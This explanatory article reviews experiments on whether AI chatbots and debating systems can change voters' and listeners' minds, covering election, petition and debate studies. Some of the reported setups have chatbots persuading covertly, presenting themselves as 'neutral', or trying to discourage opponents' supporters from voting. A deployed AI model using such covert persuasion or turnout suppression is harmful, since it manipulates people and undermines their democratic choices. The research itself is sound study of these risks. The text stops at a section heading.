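# Can AI persuade voters and debate judges by fitting its arguments to the audience?

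## What does it mean to fit an argument to an audience, and how is persuasion measured?

Persuasion means changing someone's belief, position or opinion. Professional persuaders have always adjusted what they say to their listeners, and researchers now test whether AI chatbots can do the same in typed conversations with voters, donors and other members of the public. Audience tuning means using an audience's measured or predicted response to choose what to say, which evidence to cite and how to present it.

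A chatbot might try to persuade a retired nurse in Britain, who has always voted for one of the two big parties, to support proportional representation, under which a party's share of seats matches its share of votes. It could write two warm sentences about how a vote in her town should count as much as a vote in the next one, without citing anyone. It could send three hundred words within a second, with seat and vote totals from the last four elections and an official source for each. Or it could set out four dry, numbered points and quote a politician from her own party who favours the change. All three versions argue for the same policy to the same listener, but they differ in wording, sources and presentation, which covers length, tone, format and speed.

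Real messages differ just as much. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, gave chatbots different instructions around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. One chatbot used facts to argue for Kamala Harris. When a voter was worried about immigration, it described border technology, legal routes of entry and the poverty that drives people to migrate. Another chatbot, told to avoid facts, compared the Canadian candidate Mark Carney to a seasoned ship's captain and then to a gardener.

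### Tuning to the average and tuning to one person

A persuader can look for the version of an argument that works best across a whole population and send it to everyone, or it can use facts about one listener to choose or write a version for that listener. Researchers call the second approach personalisation or microtargeting.

Campaigns were choosing messages by their average effect on voters well before chatbots. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Ads were often 50% more or less persuasive than the average one. The usual theories of what makes an ad persuasive, such as new facts, anger or testimonials, did little to predict which ads would do well. What worked also changed from one election to the next, so campaigns have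 to test their ads to find out which ones persuade.

Ben Tappin, David Rand and colleagues compared the two approaches in a 2022 experiment described in MIT News' *Study*. They first showed video ads about two American policies to more than 23,000 people. Then they showed about 5,000 new participants the best ad overall, an ad picked at random, or an ad that a statistical model had matched to their characteristics. A control group saw only basic information. Matching on one characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. Matching on several characteristics added no extra benefit, and the benefit of matching varied considerably between the two policies.

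The chatbots in the newer experiments run on large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment and write by repeating that prediction. Developers then add post-training, which is further training to make the model behave in a chosen way, such as answering questions, keeping a certain tone or refusing some requests. Post-training can also make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations from an earlier round, and separately used a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. Such training can tune a model to the average listener, or to individual listeners if the training data include facts about each one. A prompt gives the model written instructions at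 the time of use without changing the model itself.

The two kinds of tuning are harder to separate in a conversation, because the listener keeps supplying information. In their Polish experiment, Lin and colleagues normally told the model which candidate the voter preferred and how strongly, how likely the voter was to turn out, and which issue the voter cared about. For comparison, they wrote a "non-personalised" prompt that prohibited any tailoring, but even there they instructed the model to acknowledge each message briefly so that the exchange would not feel abrupt. Experiments on personalisation in chat therefore compare more tailoring with less, and a result of "no difference" does not mean that a chatbot could ignore the other person altogether.

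### From a conversation to a number

The attitude studies in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) are typical experiments. Each participant first rated a British policy position on three scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Software then randomly assigned the participant to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control group, whose members chatted with an AI about a non-political subject. Conversations with a persuader lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, everyone answered the same three questions again.

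The persuasive effect is the difference in average attitude after the exchange between people who met the persuader and the control group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups start at an average of 48 on the 0–100 scale, and that the persuaded group ends at 58 and the control group at 50. The effect is 58 − 50 = 8 points. The persuaded group rose by 10 points, but 2 of those are not credited to the persuader because the control group also rose by 2 without anyone trying to persuade them, perhaps because people reconsider when they are asked the same question twice.

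Random assignment makes comparing the groups fair because they should be alike on average in age, party and stubbornness, as well as in traits nobody measured. If participants chose their own group, those more willing to change their minds might choose to hear the argument. Dropouts can undo some of this balance. In the first two studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, about one participant in twenty left before the final questions, and fewer left the AI and control groups than the groups with human persuaders. The researchers recalculated their results under assumptions about the missing participants that were unfavourable to AI, and AI still had the lead.

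An average effect of 8 points does not mean that 8% of voters switched sides, because the number who switch depends on where each person started and how far each one moved. If a hundred people each move up by 8 points, only those who started between 43 and 49 cross the midpoint of 50. An opponent who started at 20 is still an opponent at 28, and a supporter who started at 70 was already on side. If five people started between 43 and 49, five switch. If instead ten people move up by 80 points and ninety don't move, the average is still 8 points, but ten people switch.

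Many papers use "percentage points" both for steps on an attitude scale and for shares of people, which makes the two easy to confuse. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with expert persuaders, AI shifted average attitudes by roughly 13 points on the attitude scale, while 48% of the people who started out opposed ended up in support, compared with 24 to 34% after a conversation with a human. Results on other scales have to be converted before they can be compared. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports shifts of 0.05 to 0.08 of a unit on its own narrow scale, which equal 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

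Any such figure is an estimate, since a different thousand participants would have given a slightly different one. Researchers report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, if the experiment were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting ranges would contain the true value. AI's lead over ordinary online workers in the same study was 8.2 points, with an interval from 6.7 to 9.7. Zero is far outside that range, so chance is unlikely to explain the lead.

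In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), generic messages from GPT-4 moved readers by 6.20 points and messages tailored to the reader by 4.83. We can't tell from this experiment which approach was better, because if there were no true difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large more than one time in five.

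Preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data, guards against a different error. A researcher who tries twenty comparisons can expect about one to look real by luck, and could then publish that one alone.

### Attitudes, votes, verdicts and acts

Attitude ratings are the most common measure of persuasion in this research and the cheapest to collect. Researchers also ask people how they intend to vote, have judges decide who won, or watch what people actually do. These measures often give different results, and noise is only part of the reason.

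Vote intention includes both which candidate people prefer and how likely they are to vote, so measuring only one can miss part of a chatbot's effect. In the American experiment, Lin and colleagues asked participants to rate their preference between Harris and Donald Trump and their likelihood of voting, each from 0 to 100, and to say whom they would choose if the election were held that day. Preference moved mostly among people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. Likelihood of voting rose among people who already supported that candidate, by 2.6 points for Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot and 2.4 points for Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris one. There was no detectable change in likelihood of voting among people who opposed the chatbot's candidate.

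A judge's verdict is a less direct measure of persuasion. A judge can decide that one side argued better without changing their own opinion, and in competitive debating judges are expected to keep the two separate. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that written messages people think well of are often persuasive too, but that improving people's opinion of a message does not necessarily change their attitude to the issue.

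Hackenburg and colleagues provide indirect evidence on whether success with debate judges carries over to changing people's attitudes. They recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and these debaters shifted attitudes by 8.3 points. Amateurs whom the researchers had picked from an online tournament, solely for how far they changed people's attitudes, shifted them by 7.2 points, and the intervals around the two figures overlap. Years of success with judges seem to have given the debaters little advantage over amateurs selected in a few weeks, though the debaters had trained for speeches, not typed chat.

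The most surprising disagreement among measures of persuasion involves real actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions with their own name and email address. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These percentage points are shares of people, so the second result means about twenty extra signers for every hundred participants.

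The approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The researchers found the first result through exploratory analysis but preregistered the test for the second, which makes the second more credible. Still, eight or fifteen data points are too few to rule out a moderate relation, and the strategies differed so little in the signatures they won that a relation would have been hard to detect.

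The more convincing sign is that supplying facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for gaining signatures. It raised signatures by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the techniques. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes shifted mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Supporters may need a push to act rather than the reasons that doubters need.

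In earlier research, whether AI matched human communicators also depended on which outcome was measured. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang that pooled 121 experiments comparing the two. AI did as well as humans on attitudes and actual behaviour, but worse on what people said they intended to do.

### Better than which humans?

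AI's measured advantage in persuasion also depends on the opponent and the conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues found AI 8.2 points ahead of online workers and 4.6 points ahead of elite debaters who had chosen the topics and prepared for them. When the debaters had also had coaching and AI was held to human message length and typing speed, its lead was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

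Sometimes the comparison changes the medium along with the speaker. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), an experiment with 5,198 participants, the chatbot held a conversation while the human advocate appeared in a video. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation is itself an advantage. A chat with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than a 200-word message written by the same model, and with the larger GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.6 points. Some of a chatbot's lead over a video may come from the back-and-forth, which a human volunteer could also offer.

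Television advertisements are easier to beat than a live opponent, but they may be the relevant comparison for a campaign deciding where to spend its money. In the archive Hewitt and colleagues analysed, the average ad moved stated vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in 2018 races below the presidential level, by 1.2 in the equivalent 2020 races, and by 0.8 in the 2020 presidential race. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) compares the American chatbot result, 2 to 3 points on the candidate scale, with an estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, although the first figure is in scale points and the second is a share of voters.

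On stated vote choice, the pro-Harris chatbot raised support for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised support for Trump by 1.4. Both figures are still above the 0.8 for a presidential ad, though by less than the original comparison suggests. They are changes from before the conversation to after it, and every participant talked with a chatbot supporting one of the candidates, so there was no neutral conversation to compare against.

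## Can a conversation with an AI change how people intend to vote?

Before three national elections, Lin and colleagues asked voters to chat with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. After the chat, people in each country leaned further towards that candidate. The change was small in the United States and several times larger in Canada and Poland. In a fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the change was larger still for some voters.

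### Three elections

The American experiment ran from 22 August to 5 September 2024, with 2,306 people from two online survey platforms. Each person rated their preference from 0 (strongly Harris) to 100 (strongly Trump). A randomly chosen half then picked the policy issue that mattered most to them from a list of 19. The other half picked the personal quality they most wanted in a candidate, such as integrity or competence. Everyone wrote a few sentences about why that issue or quality mattered and how the candidates differed on it. The software gave a language model these answers, the person's preference score and their stated likelihood of voting, and randomly assigned the model to argue for Harris or Trump.

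The conversation lasted three rounds. Americans typed about 32 words in their first message and slightly fewer in each later one, while Poles typed about 15, so the AI wrote most of the conversation. In the American experiment, the AI could search the internet before replying. It also had instructions to make its own candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the other candidate's supporters less likely to vote. Its attempts to discourage voting had no detectable effect.

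In 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians, choosing between Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre, and 2,118 Poles, choosing between Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki. This time everyone discussed a policy issue, and the AI no longer tried to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting. The researchers also varied the model, using GPT and DeepSeek in both countries and Llama only in Canada, and found no significant difference in how persuasive the models were. Many participants talked to a chatbot that was restricted in how it could argue, so the main Canadian and Polish results come from the smaller groups who talked to the standard version.

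| Election | People who met the standard chatbot | Gap in candidate preference, in points (95% interval) | Gap in stated vote, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 766 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | 523 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

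Every gap in the table is between people who talked to opposing chatbots. The Canadian figure of 10 points is the difference between people whose chatbot argued for Poilievre and people whose chatbot argued for Carney. A campaign would run only one of these chatbots, so it should expect roughly half that effect. The pro-Carney chatbot moved people 4.6 points from before the chat to after it, the pro-Poilievre chatbot moved them 5.2, and each Polish chatbot moved them about 5.2. Like the American before-and-after figures, these lack a neutral chat for comparison.

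The American gap was larger when the conversation was about policy (about 3.8 points) than when it was about the candidates' personal qualities (about 1.9). Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 3.9 points towards her. People who already favoured the chatbot's candidate moved less, partly because most started at or near the end of the scale and had almost no room to go further.

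Lin and colleagues suggest several reasons why Americans moved less than Canadians and Poles. Americans had already heard a lot about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so a few more facts may have added little. The contest had only two serious parties. The AI also gave Americans a mixed message by praising a candidate to voters who opposed that candidate while trying to make them less interested in voting. The experiments can't separate these explanations because the countries differed in all three ways.

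### A ballot measure few people had settled views on

The Massachusetts experiment fits the idea that people change their views more on subjects they know less about. In the week before the November 2024 vote, about 500 people discussed Question 4, a proposal to legalise and regulate psychedelic substances, with a chatbot that argued for either "yes" or "no". Among those who started between 20 and 80 on the 0–100 scale of support, the "yes" group ended 22.7 points above the "no" group.

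Unlike the candidate experiments, this one had a control group, although only for people with strong opinions. Strong opponents who talked with the "yes" chatbot ended 14.8 points more favourable than those in the control group. Strong supporters who talked with the "no" chatbot ended 5.6 points less favourable than strong supporters in the control group. So persuasion caused at least some of the change in opinion in these chats. The size of the effect is less certain, because only 99 strong opponents took part and the 95% interval for them runs from 6 to almost 24 points.

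The strong opponents also softened by 7.6 points towards legalising drugs in general, but their views on cannabis did not detectably change. Most people have probably had years to make up their minds about cannabis, much as Americans had with Trump.

### What happened when the AI could not use facts

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues barred some participants' chatbots from using facts, evidence or reasoned argument. These chatbots relied on stories, warmth and metaphors instead. The gap in candidate preference between people who talked to opposing chatbots shrank from 10.0 points to about 4.2 in Canada, and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. Without facts, the pro-Nawrocki chatbot had almost no effect overall, and Nawrocki's own supporters became 3.3 points less favourable to him. Some of that drop may be an artefact, because people who start near the top of a scale have more room to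 fall than to rise.

The results for stated votes are less consistent. Without facts, the pro-Poilievre chatbot's gain in stated votes fell clearly, from 7.2 percentage points to 2.5. The gains for Carney and for both Polish candidates in the first round were also smaller without facts, but chance could explain those differences.

One of the referees who reviewed the paper for *Nature* doubted that this experiment tested the effect of facts. The instructions prohibited "rationality", "critical thinking" and any persuasion that relied on reasons, which the referee called "extremely lobotomizing". In their reply, which *Nature* published with the referees' reports in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers included sample messages to show that the restricted chatbot still wrote coherent appeals. They also reported that the instructions had almost eliminated facts and evidence,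 as intended, but had sharply reduced other things too, including answers to likely objections and questions that prompt people to think. The referee was therefore partly right. The experiment is good evidence that reasoned argument accounts for most of the persuasion in these chats, but weaker evidence that facts alone account for it.

Other changes to the instructions mattered much less. The standard prompt told the AI to be respectful and factual, to use analogies and to acknowledge the voter's views. When the researchers deleted that advice in Poland and told the AI only to win the person over, it argued in much the same way, though with less storytelling, and the gap was still about 8 points. Forbidding it to personalise its messages made no detectable difference.

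### How strong is the comparison with advertising?

Vargiu and Nai wrote that AI persuasion seems to operate "on a different scale" from political advertising. They had reviewed Lin and colleagues' paper for *Nature*, so their reading is informed, but it is not a separate test. Their evidence on advertising came from two earlier papers, one by Kalla and Broockman and one by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck. Lin and colleagues did not randomly assign anyone to watch an advertisement, so the comparison is between people who chatted with an AI in 2024 and different people who saw ads in earlier elections.

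That matters because the two kinds of study differ in more than whether a chatbot or an ad did the persuading. The chat lasted several minutes and dealt with the subject the person had just named as most important. An ad usually lasts half a minute or less and is the same for everyone. Researchers also normally compare people who saw an ad with people who didn't, whereas the American 2.9 points is the gap between people who talked to opposing chatbots, each of which may have moved people by only about 1.5 points.

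Another *Nature* referee asked the researchers to tone down a claim that chatbots were "meaningfully more persuasive than traditional ads". The researchers had already added a sentence to the paper conceding that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional political ads, particularly in the American presidential election. The concession is the fairer summary of the American results. The 5-point shifts in Canada and Poland look far bigger than any in the advertising research, but that research comes from American campaigns, and a good ad might also have moved Canadians and Poles more than it moves Americans.

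Voters are also harder to reach with a chatbot than with an ad, because people can see an ad without asking for it but must choose to stay and type to a chatbot. Lin and colleagues expect this to be a major obstacle, especially with the other side's supporters, whose views shifted most in the experiments but who have the least reason to talk to a rival's chatbot.

### Would the same people have moved outside an experiment?

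A referee also suggested that people who join survey panels and agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than the average voter, who is busier and more cynical. The researchers agreed and added this to the paper as a limitation. Their exploratory analyses also point in that direction, since people who trusted AI more shifted further and people who were more involved in politics shifted less, though both groups did shift.

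Sources conflict on what participants knew beforehand. Nature Asia (2025), in a press summary of the research, says they knew the AI would try to persuade them. According to the paper's supplement, the researchers told them that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact and that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental". The researchers explained only afterwards that they had instructed it to persuade. The supplement is the better guide because it describes the procedure in detail. Participants could presumably tell within a message or two that the AI favoured one candidate, but they had first been told it was neutral, which a real campaign could not honestly say. Asked about trust in machines, the researchers cited other studies in which it made no difference whether people believed a message came from an AI or a human. Those studies don't show whether a chatbot would be as persuasive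 if it introduced itself as working for the Trump campaign.

Participants may also have reported a change of mind because they guessed that the researchers hoped for one. Survey platforms pay people to take part, and someone who has just had a polite conversation about Carney may move the slider a little towards him to be cooperative. The chatbots without facts are a rough check on this. They argued for the same candidates just as openly, so participants who wanted to please had much the same cue, yet the gap between opposing chatbots was less than half as large. Politeness could explain some or all of the 2 to 4 points that remained, but it is a poor explanation for the rest unless people feel more obliged to agree with someone who has given them reasons.

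Referees raised two concerns about the 0–100 scale. A Trump supporter who moves from 100 to 98 will still vote for Trump, and a score of 50 could mean that someone likes both candidates or dislikes both. The researchers responded by pointing to the separate question about how people would vote if the election were held that day, which let participants choose a third candidate or not voting. Those answers shifted by about as much as the preference scores did. In Canada and Poland, roughly one in ten participants who had not initially supported the chatbot's candidate said after the chat that they would vote for that candidate.

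A referee also objected that the researchers had run dozens of statistical tests, some of which would look significant by chance. The researchers resisted at first, saying they had preregistered their main analyses, but then added a correction for the number of tests. The main results remained significant after the correction. The researchers dropped one minor claim, about a difference between strong supporters and strong opponents of psychedelics.

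Even after the correction, every outcome was self-reported. Lin and colleagues didn't measure turnout or donations, and they told participants about the persuasion before election day to avoid influencing real votes. About a third of the American effect remained a month later, but this was also measured by survey.

### From opinions to signatures and donations

Hackenburg and colleagues measured real actions in petition experiments with 14,779 British adults. They randomly assigned each participant one of eight live petitions, run by organisations such as the Woodland Trust and Save the Children, on subjects from facial recognition to pig welfare. The AI tried to persuade participants to sign without revealing this aim, while a control group chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling. The conversations averaged seven minutes.

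The researchers counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website, filled in the form, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and clicked to sign. That is harder to do out of politeness than moving a slider. Signing still rose by well over ten percentage points in both experiments, which ran in September 2025 and March 2026. The researchers found these effects similar to, and in many cases larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages in earlier petition experiments, although the earlier studies varied widely.

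The effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, participants received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could give some of it to the organisation behind the petition. Those the AI had tried to persuade gave 8p more on average. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave money with that organisation when they could redirect it to GiveWell, which evaluates charities. In a tedious task that raised 3p for the organisation with each click, they made only 2.3 more clicks out of a possible 100, and even that result depended on a single petition about child poverty. In the second experiment, participants decided where to send 25p, and persuasion raised the organisation's share of those choices by 6.1 percentage points. An AI has since beaten professional canvassers at winning charity donations, in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with expert persuaders.

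How much participants said they had learned helps explain why the chatbot versions that changed attitudes most did not also win the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, those that people said they learned more from also tended to change attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between reported learning and signing was −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlations in the second experiment were almost the same, at 0.85 and −0.16.

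The choice of strategy also affected attitudes much more than signatures. In the second experiment, the eight strategies' effects on support for the petition ranged from almost nothing to a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers were spread). Among the single techniques, helping people plan when and how they would act won the most signatures, followed closely by leading them through a series of small commitments. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that getting people into the conversation may be a bigger obstacle than choosing what to say in it.

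This weakens any inference from Lin and colleagues' results to behaviour. Facts drove the change in stated preferences in Canada and Poland, but facts about the issue were the least effective way to get signatures. Voting differs from signing, though, because a change of attitude may be enough to change the vote of someone who will go to the polls anyway. Someone who already likes the candidate but might stay at home needs a reason to act.

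The election experiments had mixed results for that second group. Supporters in the United States said they were slightly more likely to vote after talking to their own candidate's chatbot. In Poland, the stated likelihood of voting rose by 4.4 points among Trzaskowski's supporters who talked to his chatbot, relative to those who talked to the opposing one, but there was no such increase among Nawrocki's supporters. In Canada there was no detectable difference for either candidate. Canadian supporters who were less than certain to vote before the chat rated their likelihood more than 5 points higher afterward, but people who give an unusually low answer the first time tend to give a higher one the second time anyway.

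### Ballots

None of these experiments measured how people actually voted. Participants saw the petition as soon as the conversation ended, and signing it took perhaps a minute. An election may be weeks away, and by then voters will have heard from the other side, friends and the news. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that they paid participants for their attention and that the actions they studied required little of them.

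A campaign or research team could test whether a chatbot affects turnout by offering it to randomly selected registered voters and then checking public records, which in the United States show who voted but not whom they voted for. To test whether the chatbot changed people's choice of candidate, researchers would have to offer it in randomly chosen precincts and compare the official counts there with those in other precincts. If few people accepted the offer, even a 5-point shift among those who did would be very hard to see in the totals.

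## Can AI beat skilled human debaters?

The chatbots in the election and petition experiments had no opponent, whereas a debater has to win over an audience while someone else rebuts their points and argues the other side. A human champion beat IBM's purpose-built debating system in 2019. By 2026, researchers had found that a language model was about as good as experienced debaters in formal debates, and that newer models were much better than world-class debaters at changing people's minds in typed, one-to-one conversations.

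### IBM's Project Debater

IBM began building Project Debater in 2012 to debate a champion on stage. In the format described in *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021), both sides had 15 minutes to prepare after learning the motion, the statement they would argue over. Each then gave two speeches of up to four minutes and a closing statement of up to two. The audience voted on the motion before and after the debate, and whichever side gained more votes won.

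A chatbot today can do all of this with one language model. Slonim and colleagues considered using a single model implausible when they designed their system, so they divided the work among four components.

The first found arguments in a collection of about 400 million newspaper articles. IBM's software split the articles into sentences in advance and indexed them by the words, names and Wikipedia topics they contained. Once it had the motion, it searched the index for sentences likely to state a claim or give evidence, ranked them with neural networks and classified each one as for or against. It could also widen the search to related topics, so for a motion on the American two-party system, it might look for arguments about multi-party systems too.

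The second component was a library of general arguments that people had written or edited. When the motion is to ban something, for example, a debater can often argue that a ban will create a black market. The library also held quotations, analogies and answers to common arguments.

The third prepared rebuttals by listing claims the opponent might make and looking for a reply to each. It then converted the opponent's speech to text, checked which expected claims had come up and retrieved the replies. If the opponent said something unexpected, the system could do little except give stock responses to familiar words such as "harmful".

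The last component assembled the speech by dropping repetitive arguments, grouping the rest by theme and arranging them into paragraphs with a template. To choose strong arguments, it used a neural network that IBM had trained on people's judgements of which evidence was more convincing. This was a simple form of audience tuning, aimed at the average listener.

IBM's Project Debater first debated in public in June 2018, before a few dozen people. As Open to Debate's *An IBM computer debates humans, and wins, in a new, nuanced competition* reports, Noa Ovadia, a former Israeli champion, argued against subsidies for space exploration and gained two votes. Project Debater then argued for more telemedicine against Dan Zafrir and gained nine votes. IBM had picked the topics from a curated list but had not trained the system on them. According to IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate*, most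 of the audience at the first debate said they had learned more from Project Debater than from Ovadia, even though it lost.

The same thing happened at a bigger event in San Francisco in February 2019, when Project Debater faced Harish Natarajan, a finalist at the 2016 world championships. Project Debater argued that governments should subsidise preschools, and Natarajan won the vote. Yet more than half of the audience said Project Debater had enriched their knowledge, compared with about 20% for Natarajan, according to VentureBeat (2019). Fortune (2019) also reported that the audience learned more from the machine, but Government Technology reported the opposite.

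The starting vote explains part of the loss. Before the debate, 79% of the audience already supported subsidies and 13% opposed them, so Project Debater could gain at most 21%, while Natarajan could gain 87%. Slonim, the project's lead scientist, also said on stage afterwards that the system's rhetorical skills "still were not at the level of Harish [Natarajan]", Government Technology reported. Natarajan had argued that the money would mostly go to middle-class families who send their children to preschool anyway. A listener could find that a good reason to vote against subsidies even if they accepted everything Project Debater said about the benefits of preschool. With one debate and such a lopsided starting vote, we can't tell how much each of these factors mattered.

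Slonim and colleagues therefore tested the system on 78 motions. For each one, 15 online raters read opening speeches without knowing who or what had written them. Project Debater scored well above the other automatic systems, including one that used GPT-2, an early language model, and slightly below human experts. In a fuller test, raters read two speeches by Project Debater with a human expert's opposing speech between them. Asked how much they agreed that Project Debater's performance was "decent", they gave an average score of at least 4 out of 5 on 50 of the 78 motions.

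The system also made mistakes no human debater would, such as bringing up arguments about livestock on a motion to increase the use of artificial insemination. In a separate set of 36 motions, the debates that IBM's own raters scored highest averaged 1,496 words across the three speeches, while the lowest-scoring group averaged 793. This is an early sign that having more to say helps, though the system tended to run short on topics it also handled badly in other ways.

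Slonim and colleagues concluded that humans still beat AI at debate. In Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans*, Chris Reed, a computer scientist who watched the 2019 contest, called the project "a tour de force of innovative engineering" but said its performance on stage was "far from perfect".

### Language models in formal debates

By 2024, researchers were building debaters out of general-purpose language models. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) describes a system in which several AI agents work together on a case. Both an automatic judge and human judges ranked its best versions level with or above ten human debaters. The direct comparison with humans rests on only 30 debates.

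In a larger test, *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns. Five raters then read an anonymised version, chose a winner and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

The model won 51.2% of the time, which is too close to half to tell whether it was slightly better or slightly worse than its average opponent. In 100 debates between equal sides, the result would often be several percentage points away from 50%. The model did better by average score, ranking sixth out of 21, but each human took part in only about five debates, so a few good or bad ones could move someone several places.

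The model generally scored higher than the humans on measures of presentation, such as clarity, confidence and formality. They scored about the same on most measures of substance, including how convincing and original the arguments were and how good the evidence was. Polished writing may therefore explain much of the model's ranking.

Raters' own opinions tended to move towards the side they chose as the winner, whether human or AI. Some raters may have changed their minds because that side argued better, but others may have chosen it because they had come to agree with it, so this doesn't show that winning a debate changes minds.

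A much more lopsided result comes from American policy debate, a school and college format in which one team proposes a specific plan and the other attacks it. Teams rely heavily on "cards", long quotations from published sources, each with a short summary of what it is meant to prove. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, which can produce all eight speeches of such a debate. Its agents search more than three million cards from real tournaments, draft an argument, criticise it and search again until a reviewing agent approves the argument or they reach a set number of rounds.

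DeepDebater won 17 of 20 simulated debates (85%) against cases that people had written earlier, so no human was there to answer its arguments. Twenty debates are also too few to estimate its win rate precisely. Even if we treat them as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval is about 62% to 97%.

The bigger problem is that the judge was another AI, Google's Gemini. Language models may rate writing higher when it resembles their own, or give more credit than a human would for a long speech that answers every point. Gemini's explanations often praised the amount of evidence and the thorough, line-by-line replies. Roush and colleagues had two other models judge the same transcripts, which resulted in win rates of 80% and 83% for DeepDebater. (The second figure is odd, since no whole number of wins out of 20 gives 83%.) Agreement between language models doesn't show how a human judge would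 decide, and one of the two, GPT-4.1, was closely related to the model that wrote DeepDebater's speeches.

Five experienced debate coaches rated three of the system's arguments at 4.32 out of 5 for quality and three human arguments at 3.65. The human arguments were chosen at random from the tournament archive, so this result doesn't show that the system could beat a champion in a full debate.

### Expert persuaders in conversation

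In all of these contests, somebody judged which side had debated better. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their experiments with expert persuaders, instead measured how far each persuader changed the mind of the person they were talking to. Every conversation was one-to-one and typed, with no opposing debater or third-party judge.

The four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each conversation was about one of ten British policy positions. The AI models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and the researchers told all of them to persuade mainly by giving information, which had worked best in earlier research.

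The human persuaders came from four groups. The first was 132 ordinary online workers, who earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the best tenth. To find amateurs who were more persuasive, the researchers ran a four-round tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 workers tried to persuade 2,634 other people. The researchers invited about the top 10% to compete against AI, and 87 did.

The third group was the 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions and 11 continental champions. They chose the ten policy positions by vote, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research each. The fourth group was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who earned £140 an hour and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters and tournament winners also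 earned a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the better they did relative to AI.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in attitude relative to the control group, in points | AI's lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
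| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

AI was ahead of every group, although its lead was much smaller when the researchers surveyed the listeners again months later. It led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. The lead was larger with listeners who initially supported the policy less, and somewhat larger with those who knew less about it.

A few people could be better than AI even if their group's average is lower, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments. The most persuasive person, a coached debater, moved listeners by 9.9 points, 4 points less than AI's average. Each estimate was based on few conversations, from an average of about 8 for the ordinary workers to about 25 for the coached debaters, so the statistical model pulled unusual results towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, only 3 of the 318 estimates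 were significantly above AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance. If there are people who can beat AI at this task, they are rare or weren't in these groups. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

Listeners did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI, and telling them might have changed the result. In the informal debates in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, people who knew or suspected that AI was involved were more critical of the arguments. But the studies that Lin and colleagues cited found that AI was no less persuasive when people knew it was involved.

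### Raising money for charity

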